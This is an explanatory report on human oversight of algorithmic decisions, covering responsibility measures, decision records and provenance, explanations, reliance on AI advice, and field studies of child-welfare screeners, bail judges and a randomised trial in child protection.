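Douer and Meyer ran two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University to test whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first, 60 participants played the role of a quality-control worker in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed the system's classification. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

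Douer and Meyer made the items hard for half the participants to classify by using heights that overlapped a great deal between categories. Every participant did 100 trials with a system that was 69% accurate and 100 with one that was 87% accurate.

In the second experiment, all 30 participants were poor judges, and both systems were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. However, one system used a much more cautious threshold, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also showed red for 65% of intact ones. The experiment tested the model's less obvious prediction that people rely far more on their own judgement with the cautious system, because its threshold reflects different priorities from theirs.

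| Participants | System | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judges | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Poor judges | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good judges | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Good judges | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Poor judges (second experiment) | Accurate, matching threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Poor judges (second experiment) | Accurate, cautious threshold | 73% | 85% |

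The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, so the model puts the six situations in nearly the right order, but the predicted values can be far from the measured ones. Poor judges with a well-matched, accurate system contributed more than three times as much as they should have, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias. In the first experiment, they would have done better to follow the light every time.

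Douer and Meyer think that these participants overestimated their own ability. That is plausible, but the instructions may also have contributed. Participants were told that their mission was to rate and compare two systems, which could have encouraged them to test the light when they should have followed it. They also learned after each trial whether they had been right. A caseworker seldom gets such feedback, so she might overestimate or underestimate the system.

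Participants also rated their own contribution, and the average ratings followed the measured scores closely. But further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good people thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If the same is true in an office, a caseworker's account of her own influence may largely reflect her opinion of the software.

### From averages to single decisions

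The measure assumes stationarity, meaning that the underlying probabilities stay the same during data collection. It also assumes that the analyst knows these probabilities or can estimate them from enough cases. Suppose the supplier changes a setting so that the system flags 50 claims in 1,000 instead of 200. If Ruth still refuses 95% of flagged claims and 1% of the rest, her score rises from 0.17 to 0.29 although her habits are the same. Learning and tiredness also violate stationarity, because they change the habits themselves. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times and checking how much the result changes when the inputs do.

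Even a reliable average may be a poor guide to one bad decision. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli dairy, where a sensor alerts the operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and an operator who obeys a false alert pumps detergent into the milk. Checking a tank in person takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production. Given these figures, an operator who wants to minimise losses should obey every alert, even one he suspects is false. His score is then 0 because the alerts determine everything he does.

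Douer and colleagues then described to staff a case in which an operator acted on a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all held the operator fully responsible. Only five people answered, and the researchers call the replies anecdotal. They worry that organisations will blame operators who were right to trust a system, which would make those operators moral crumple zones.

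The managers had a point, though. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours. A quick call to him might have saved the milk. The score of 0 describes the best policy for alerts in general, but this operator could have found out that this alert was unusual.

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) later proposed two measures for single events. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares the probabilities she should have assigned using the system's output alone, her own evidence alone, and both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the one from her own evidence, the larger her share. The second is how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew at the time.

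In a worked example, a system raises an alarm, which by itself implies a 72% chance of a real problem. The operator's own evidence implies a 1% chance, and the two together imply 8%. She ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. Her share of the information is 79%, so the decision rests mostly on what she saw herself. It is also fully reasonable, because ignoring the alarm has the higher expected value, though a forum that knew only the outcome might well blame her.

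The reasonableness score is less exact than it looks. Its formula is exponential, so most actions score close to 0 or 1, and the result depends on the units the analyst uses for costs and benefits. In the example, acting on the alarm scores almost 0, but it scores about 0.2 if the analyst divides every cost and benefit by ten, even though the decision is the same.

### How responsible people feel

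None of these scores measures whether a person feels responsible for what happens. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this in an online experiment in which 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as a low battery or strong wind, and then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six actions and others with four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

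Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The effect was large: by a standard conversion of the test statistic, the number of available actions accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the ranked answers. Participants with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and that they understood less about it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ significantly either, but the results include a difference between the groups with one action and six.

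Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have some meaningful choice. But nobody in any group could have saved the drone in the last video, so the choices only looked meaningful. Plausible options can apparently make people feel responsible for an outcome they had no power to change. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. Rejecting every action was arguably a pseudo-choice, since it could not resolve the situation. Participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

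The participants presumably had little experience with drones, and nothing real was at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller at work. It may also change over time. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports from the same experiment that participants with one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that both gaps were wider in later rounds than after the first. The session took about 40 minutes, whereas a caseworker might spend years using a screen that offers little except a button to confirm.

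In the first nine videos, participants who had only one action available saved the drone more often than the others, because the AI had left them only the right answer. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy. Restricting people's choices therefore clearly improved results only when they had nothing left to decide. Faas and colleagues question whether rules should require human oversight of a system that leaves people no choice.

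## Records that let a decision be reviewed and challenged

Measuring a caseworker's influence on a decision requires a record of what the system recommended and what she then did. An appeals panel needs the same record, because without it the panel can question the named caseworker but can't check her answers. If she handles 200 flagged claims a week, she will have seen about 5,200 more by the time an appeal reaches the panel six months later. She will probably reread the file, think of a reason for refusing the claim, and mistake it for a memory, so her answers may be guesses even if she is honest.

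### From commissioning to investigation

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records that someone would need to assess the whole process and any single decision. They took the approach from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges in this field generally ask whether an official reached a decision properly, for example by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the decision was right. A court can apply this relevance test to a machine-learning model without knowing how the model works inside, by looking at which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, and what data was entered for the decision under review.

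Cobbe and colleagues divide the framework's four stages into twelve steps. The first stage, commissioning, covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the system. The organisation records why it wanted the system, what the system replaced, which risks it identified and what it agreed with the supplier. Board minutes and consultants' reports may also be relevant. These records show who accepted the risks and on what grounds. The contract should also oblige the supplier to provide information later, or the organisation may be unable to answer questions about its own decisions.

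Model building covers collecting data, preparing it, and training and testing the model. The records should show whether the model suited its purpose and whether anyone tested it on people like the claimant. Many choices that look technical also need a justification. A developer who wants to predict how well students will do might use their grade average as a stand-in for success, and a reviewer should be able to find out why. The records should also state how the developers defined a good result. When critics called an American model for predicting reoffending racially biased, its developers replied that it was fair, but the two sides were using different definitions of fairness, which no model could in practice satisfy at the same time.

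The decision-making stage covers deployment, use and consequences. Its records include staff training and manuals, the data that went into the model, the model's output, what the user saw on the screen and did next, and what happened to the claimant afterwards. These records show how the organisation reached a particular decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice often differs from the written procedure. For example, a manual that tells caseworkers to read the whole file is poor evidence that they read it.

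The last stage, investigation, consists of audits and disclosures. For each audit, the organisation records who carried it out, what they found and what changed as a result. For each disclosure, it records what information it released and to whom. A panel can then ask whether somebody already knew about a fault and did nothing about it.

Recording everything would be impractical and might hide what matters, since a panel that receives thousands of pages of system logs may never find the page it needs. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ask for information that is relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. To meet this standard, the office has to consider which forums are likely to review its decisions before it buys the program, when it knows least about what will go wrong.

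### Tracing a result through its data

An organisation can keep good records of its own work and still not know where its data came from. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out in *Decision Provenance* that organisations usually cannot track data once it passes to somebody else. A faulty sensor in one system may disrupt another much later without anyone seeing the connection.

Data provenance is the history of where data came from, where it went, and what people or programs did to it. Researchers already record it so that others can reproduce their results. Decision provenance applies the same methods to the whole chain of data and systems behind a decision, and to the decision's effects. Singh and colleagues compare it to tracking parts through a supply chain. An investigator can work backwards from a bad decision to find its source, or forwards from bad data to find every decision it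 affected. The records may clear people as well as incriminate them. They can also prevent errors, for instance if a program uses them to reject expired data. Order records in markets and the action logs of AI agents serve related purposes.

### One refused claim

In a made-up case, Marta claims a benefit with a monthly income limit of £1,200. The program flags her claim, the caseworker confirms the refusal, and Marta appeals.

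The panel starts with the record of the decision. Version 7 of the program received an income figure of £1,450 for February and flagged the claim. Two minutes after opening the file, the caseworker confirmed the flag and wrote "over the limit, agrees with tax register". But Marta's payslip shows that she earned £725. The provenance record shows that Marta's payroll company had sent the tax agency February's payslips twice, and that the office copied the doubled figure from the agency's register on 1 March. The agency deleted the duplicates a week later, but the office had already refused the claim.

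The caseworker did check the flag, but against the same register that had caused the program's error, so her check could not have caught the mistake. The earlier records reflect worse on her managers. Their impact assessment had identified a risk for people with irregular earnings, and the supplier's tests had found that one in six flags was wrong for this group, compared with one in twenty overall. The office still allowed only two minutes per file. The record of consequences shows that the refusal also ended Marta's rent discount, which somebody now has to restore.

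Suppose the office had not logged the model version. The supplier has since installed version 8, and when the office runs Marta's claim again with the correct income, no flag appears. Nobody can tell whether this is because of the corrected income or the new version. Version 7 may have flagged claims for irregular earnings alone, in which case it would have flagged Marta even at £725 and probably flagged other people whose data was correct. To find out, the panel needs the version number and a working copy of version 7.

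*Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* discusses the replacement of a model made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals had to test the new model locally and answer for how people should interpret records created under the old one.

If the caseworker's note is missing instead, the panel has only a time stamp and a record of her click, so it cannot tell whether she consulted the register or confirmed the flag without reading it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that when a person has the final say, a claimant who wants to challenge the decision also needs to understand how that person used the model's recommendation. The caseworker could give her reasons at the hearing, but by then she would know which reasons sound best and might give those instead of her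 actual ones.

Losing the record of the data source does the most damage beyond this appeal. The register now shows £725, so nobody can explain where the £1,450 came from. The panel can believe the payslip and pay Marta, but it cannot tell whether the payroll company, the agency or the office made the mistake. It also cannot find the other claimants whose payslips arrived twice, most of whom may never appeal.

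### Explanations and blame

Marta might reasonably ask for something simpler than these records, such as an explanation of why the program flagged her, whether or not the law entitles her to one. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow. For the rest, developers can add a second program that produces an explanation after the decision. One common type, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would have led to a different result, such as "You would have qualified if your income had been £250 lower."

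Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations of this kind can shift blame away from the designers. Some of it may fall on the software, because people judge others partly by their reasons, and a program that appears to give reasons can seem to deserve blame. It may also seem more capable and deliberate than a program that gives none. Blame may also fall on the affected person. An explanation that tells Marta what to change suggests that she controls the result, so a second refusal may look like her own fault. Often she has no such control. A loan applicant who lacks collateral, for example, can seldom do much about it.

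Lima and colleagues add that designers choose what an explanation contains, so designers could use both effects to avoid responsibility. They say less about users such as the caseworker, but note that users may be blamed in place of designers because users are closer to the harm. The caseworker could then become a moral crumple zone, especially if the office argues that the explanation on her screen should have alerted her.

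The claim about blaming software is the weaker part of the argument. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but people blame such systems whether or not the systems provide explanations. They infer that explanations add to the blame from other research on how people judge intention and ability. Organisations can also avoid responsibility without using explanations. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) analysed 43 cases in which people contested AI systems, and the institutions' responses included denying responsibility, playing down the harm and avoiding scrutiny.

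Explanations can also help people check a system's accuracy and fairness, and some philosophers think they help trace responsibility back to designers and users. Lima and colleagues themselves consider explainable systems necessary for using algorithms responsibly. Even the crude message about £250 is useful to Marta. If she knows the limit, she can work out that the office thinks she earned £1,450, exactly twice her pay, which gives her grounds for an appeal.

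The same message could be read as advice to earn less. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, in which a person accepts that the decision was correct but wants a different result, from contestation, in which she thinks the decision was wrong. A message for recourse is written as if the office's data were correct. A message for contestation might read: "We used an income of £1,450 from the tax register. If this is wrong, write to the claims manager, who must reply." This gives Marta a figure she can dispute and leaves the responsibility with the office.

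Lima and colleagues' worry therefore seems to be a good reason to write explanations differently, but a weak one for withholding them. They recommend using models that people can follow directly rather than adding explanations later, and they want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them. Affected people also seem to want more than an explanation. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), affected people asked for help understanding and contesting decisions, and for responsibility to be attributed appropriately.

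### Operator contestability

Marta can challenge the refusal only after it has happened. The caseworker, who has to answer for the refusal, could have stopped it. In 2025 the philosophers Buijsman and Veluwenkamp proposed a principle of operator contestability, under which people who must answer for a system's decisions need the means to challenge its output.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's proposal builds on their earlier work on defeaters, a term from the theory of knowledge for information that undermines a belief. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as Marta's payslip. An undercutting defeater, such as a warning that the register contains two identical payslips for February, shows that the system is unreliable in this case but gives no evidence about her income. They suggest that designers work through the ways a system could go wrong and build in defeaters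 for each. They applied this approach to a risk classifier used by the Dutch tax agency.

The idea is more specific than a general demand for human oversight. A reviewer could apply it by taking several flags that the office knows to be wrong and checking whether anything on the caseworker's screen would have let her see the error. If not, it is hard to justify holding her responsible for those refusals. The main limitation is that designers can only build defeaters for errors they foresee, and if the screen shows too many warnings, she may stop reading them.

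A benefits caseworker's challenges must also reach someone who can change the system. The paper on medical software describes TREWS, a sepsis alert system whose alerts clinicians could dismiss. Those dismissals had consequences for the institution only where someone measured and reviewed the patterns. Without such review, the caseworker might correctly override the same faulty flag every week for a year while the program keeps producing it.

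### The costs of keeping records

Records of what the caseworker saw, did and thought also show how she works. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited online from 21 countries. In 87% of their organisations, the systems recorded information automatically. When asked what the records were for, 47% of respondents included monitoring or improving staff performance, while only 31% included legal and regulatory compliance.

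The term "accountability capture" extends Philip Agre's 1993 observation that organisations reorganise work so that computers can track it, and that workers then adapt to the tracking. Chappidi and colleagues argue that keeping records for accountability can have the same effect. In their survey, 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described staff who altered information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Others mentioned colleagues who became depressed or less active in their work.

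Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive, and some said that staff had become more careful. These are impressions from a small sample, mostly of people with five years' experience or less. Twenty-three respondents knew of some resistance, but this does not show how many employees resisted or how often.

Keeping these records also puts claimants' privacy at risk. Marta's file now links her employer, her earnings and her rent, and a leak would expose all of them. Under data protection principles, the office must keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it, but it cannot know which refusals claimants will appeal.

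Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations might restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring workers. The panel would also benefit from such a rule. If the office uses the caseworker's notes to rate her, she has an incentive to write "checked, over the limit" on every file, and identical notes will not help the panel find out what she did on Marta's.

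## Testing whether a system improves human decisions

Notes and time stamps can show what a caseworker did with each flag, but not whether the flags improved her decisions. To find that out, the office has to measure how often she decides correctly with the system and choose a baseline for comparison. The choice matters because she might do better with the system than she did alone, but still worse than the software would have done without her.

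### Three comparisons

Comparing the caseworker's decisions with and without the system shows whether it helps her. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement of this kind human augmentation in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It may justify buying the system if a person has to make the decision anyway, as Canada's directive requires when the impact is high. But it does not show that the office needs the caseworker, since the system might do even better by itself.

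Comparing the pair with the system alone shows whether the caseworker improves the decisions. Anyone who defends human review by saying that reviewers catch the software's mistakes needs this comparison. Reviewers can catch many mistakes and still make decisions worse overall by also overturning correct outputs.

The most demanding test compares a person using the system with the person or the system alone, whichever does better. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over both "synergy", and only synergy supports the popular idea that people and machines achieve more together than either could separately.

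Suppose a panel of experts has worked out the right answer to each of 100 claims. A caseworker first decides each claim alone, then sees the system's recommendation and makes a final decision.

| Before she sees the advice | Claims | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 |
| Only the system right | 20 | 15 |
| Only the caseworker right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

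Together, the caseworker and the system get 84 claims right, compared with 75 for the caseworker alone and 85 for the system alone. The supplier could truthfully report that its software raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and a finance director could truthfully reply that the office would make fewer mistakes without the caseworker.

### Two rates of reliance

The caseworker made two kinds of mistake with the advice. She rejected it five times when it was right, and she gave up a correct answer six times when it was wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a separate rate for each habit:

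Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the system was right = 15/20 = 0.75

Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where only the person was right = 4/10 = 0.40

The caseworker and the system together decide more claims correctly than the system alone only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces. Here she corrects four by keeping her own answer and introduces five by refusing to switch to the system's, so the pair gets one fewer claim right than the system alone. If she kept switching at the same rate, she would need to keep her own answer in six of the ten cases for the pair to do better than the system.

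Both rates leave out the 70 claims on which she and the system agreed from the start, because agreement does not show whether she relied on the advice. Schemmer and colleagues criticise earlier measures for including such cases. By those measures, the caseworker ended up with the right answer in 80 of the 85 claims where the system was right, or 94%, but this figure is high largely because she already had the right answer in 65 of them.

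If both rates were 1, the pair would get 95 claims right. That is unrealistic, because some errors leave no sign that a person could notice. If all of a system's errors were like that, the best policy would be to always follow whichever was more accurate on average, the system or the person. Case-by-case judgement helps only when something in the file or on the screen distinguishes bad advice from good. The defeaters that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend are meant to provide such signs.

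Schemmer and colleagues tried out the rates on 199 people recruited online. Each participant classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, saw the system's answer after each one, and could then change their mind. About half also saw which words had influenced the system.

Without these explanations, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time and kept a correct answer 72% of the time. With them, the figures were 39% and 69%. Only the rise in switching was statistically significant, and only barely. Neither group was significantly more accurate after seeing the advice than before.

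The system was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them enough bad advice to study, but the accuracy scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. If participants had kept the same habits on ordinary reviews, and their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would have got about two-thirds right, far below the 86% they would have got by always following the system.

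Researchers have not settled on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review published in 2026, found limited research on whether existing measures are valid across different domains. The measures also treat some cases differently. If a caseworker and the system are both wrong at first and the caseworker then corrects herself, Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave out the claim, while another measure in the review counts it as appropriate reliance.

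### The results of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of the person alone, the system alone and the two together. They express each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

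On average, people did better with a system than alone (g = 0.64). But people and systems together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The imaginary caseworker is therefore typical, because the software helps her but the office would still do slightly better if it let the software decide.

When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as caseworkers do, pairs of a person and a system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.27). The pairs did better on average when the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results for creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

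Whether the person or the system performed better alone mattered even more. Pairs beat both members when the person was better (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the system when the system was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the system 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the system 73% and the pair 90%.

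They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible and fits Douer and Meyer's finding that poor judges relied too little on an accurate system. It is a problem for offices that buy software because their staff make too many mistakes, since those staff may be the least able to tell when the software is wrong. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, similarly reports that less knowledgeable users can do worse with support than automation would do alone, while experts gain little from support. He suggests that organisations might offer support to only some staff.

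Results varied widely around these averages, and most of the experiments used tasks that researchers had designed for a laboratory or an online platform. The baseline is also slightly harsh because it uses whichever of the person or the system scored higher in each experiment, and when the two are about equally good, the higher scorer is sometimes just the luckier one. This could make the person-system pairs look a little worse than they are, but it seems unlikely to explain the large gap when the system is clearly better than the person.

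In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the software's input. Only three experiments assigned people and software separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did better on average, but there are far too few results to rule out chance. A benefits office could try this division by having the software check income records while the caseworker decides whether two claimants live together.

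### What newer experiments add

Two popular ways to improve the decisions a person makes with a system are to explain the system's advice and to show how confident the system is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Later experiments help show why explanations are less useful than hoped.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer and colleagues' two rates to compare types of explanation. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the features behind the system's answer, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The examples apparently made the system more persuasive whether or not it was right.

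*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

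A total score can improve in this way whenever a system is usually right. Suppose explanations lead the caseworker to switch to the system's answer in 17 of the 20 cases where only the system is right, but to keep her own answer in only 3 of the 10 where only she is right. The pair now gets 85 claims right instead of 84, but she catches fewer of the system's errors, which makes her less useful if the office keeps her mainly as a safeguard.

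What people look at may matter more than whether they receive an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI were more likely to follow its advice and use its explanations, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the AI less. This is a correlation, so it is unclear whether reading the evidence makes people more independent or whether people who are already more independent choose to read it. Still, it gives an office some reason to show caseworkers the payslip itself as well as a paragraph about it.

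These results concern how people use advice, so they do not overturn the finding that a person and a system working together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. That finding comes from experiments published before most current models existed. Newer models are more accurate at many tasks, which should help people who work with them. But if the earlier pattern holds, these pairs will also do worse than the system alone more often, at least when choosing between fixed options.

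### Automation bias and its remedies

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two types of error that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the caseworker might refuse a flagged claim even though a payslip in the file shows that the claimant qualifies. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The caseworker might pay an unflagged claim without noticing a letter in the file saying that the claimant has moved abroad.

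Errors of omission are harder to find in a benefits office, because few people appeal against a payment they should not have received. An office that reviews only its refusals will miss these errors, so it also needs to check a sample of unflagged claims.

People can also rely on a system too little. In algorithm aversion, they ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. If the office repeatedly warns its staff about bad flags, they may also reject more of the good ones, so a test needs to measure how often they rely on each kind.

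According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, while social accountability reduces automation bias. The last finding suggests that one arrangement might serve both the accountability test and the decision-support test. The benefit probably depends on requiring people to justify accepting the system's recommendations as well as overriding them.

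Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. The caseworker would have to form her own view of the file, and would then notice any disagreement with the system. All the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment did this. They usually kept their correct answers, but they also kept most of their wrong ones when the advice was right. Deciding first may have protected them from bad advice and made them less willing to accept good advice. The experiment can't show whether it did, because no group saw the advice immediately.

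Rates of reliance can be measured only if the person makes a first decision before seeing the system's flag. In an ordinary office, a caseworker sees the flag when she opens the file and may never form a view of her own, so a test that makes her decide first could underestimate her automation bias at work. Deciding first also takes time. If she still has only two minutes per file, her first decision may be little more than a guess.

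### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Laboratory participants have little at stake and usually little expertise, so they may be a poor guide to how professionals behave. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using administrative records to predict later events such as a child's removal from home. A technical fault then made some of the scores it showed wrong, which gave the researchers a rare chance to study professionals using a faulty tool.

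Using 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, the researchers recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers had not ignored the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different calls. Among cases that the correct score would have placed in the highest-risk group, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

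Workers also did not follow the tool blindly. When it showed a "mandatory screen-in", a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers still screened in only 66% of these cases, and only 57% of those that were in the category by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The later investigations supported these choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

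De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that it helped that workers could still see the original records, including information the tool had read wrongly. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. New staff who have always worked with a score, or experienced staff who lose their skills after years of using one, might not catch the same errors.

The study shows that professionals can resist some bad advice under real conditions, but not that they outperform the tool. Even a correct score is only a prediction. The 57% investigation rate for cases wrongly marked as mandatory is high, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Nobody recorded what the workers would have decided without the score, so neither rate of reliance can be calculated.

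### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends, then recommends release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

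A fair comparison is difficult because a strict judge can achieve a low rate of misconduct by releasing few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same proportion of defendants as each judge, starting with those with the lowest predicted risk. But the judge had detained some of those defendants, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released.

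The researchers dealt with this by using the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases within each shift. Defendants with low risk scores should then be similar whichever judge they get. If a judge releases almost all of them, their behavior shows roughly how the whole group would behave, including those whom stricter judges detain. The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

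They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, without any more defendants going free. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so the findings do not depend on how police make arrests.

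The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the information the algorithm had about as well as their colleagues did, but seemed to make better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about a serious violent arrest in an unrelated case.

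An average for the whole court would have hidden this group, and a ban on overrides would have lost its contribution. But a rule that permits only good overrides would be hard to write, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were good at overriding the algorithm. The study also does not establish whether the judges decided better with the algorithm than they would have without it.

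A recommendation can influence a judge even if it contains no new information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. In Albright's interpretation, a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, some human decisions change because people expect less blame for mistakes.

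### A randomised trial

To learn whether people decide better with a system than without it, researchers ideally assign the system at random. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial with child-protection teams in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children. For about half of the households, chosen at random, a team of about five workers could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. For the rest, the teams worked as usual. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group.

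The researchers judged the decisions by what later happened to the children, using hospital records that neither the tool's developers nor the teams had used. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to between 13 and 14.

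These results are promising but not conclusive. The fall in injuries misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. They also found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even quite large changes in removals.

Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. That is a high rate compared with the 34% in a review Meyer cites of how often clinicians used decision support when it was available. Grimon and Mills counted every household assigned to the tool, whether or not its team looked at the score. This is the right approach for an office deciding whether to buy a system, because software can't help staff who ignore it.

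Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more children with high scores, or more children overall. The score summarised a family's history, which workers could already look up. Notes from the meetings suggest that the summary freed workers to think about the current allegation and what had changed in the family. If that is right, the tool improved decisions even though workers did not follow its ranking, and a test that measured agreement with the score would not have detected the benefit.

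Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams probably did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. The evidence for this is weaker, because the trial had no group of children whose cases the algorithm decided alone. Such a group was legally and practically impossible, so the researchers estimated its results.

### When accuracy is the wrong measure

A child-protection worker may accept the prediction behind a high score and still have a good reason not to investigate. The family may have had a visit last month, so another might achieve little, or the allegation may not meet the legal definition of abuse. Conversely, state law requires the Colorado teams to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore distinguish trusting a tool from adhering to it.

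A test that counts every departure from the score as an error would penalise these decisions. Bail is unusual because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could judge the overrides by a single standard. They note that judges may pursue several aims when sentencing, which would make the same comparison much harder to interpret.

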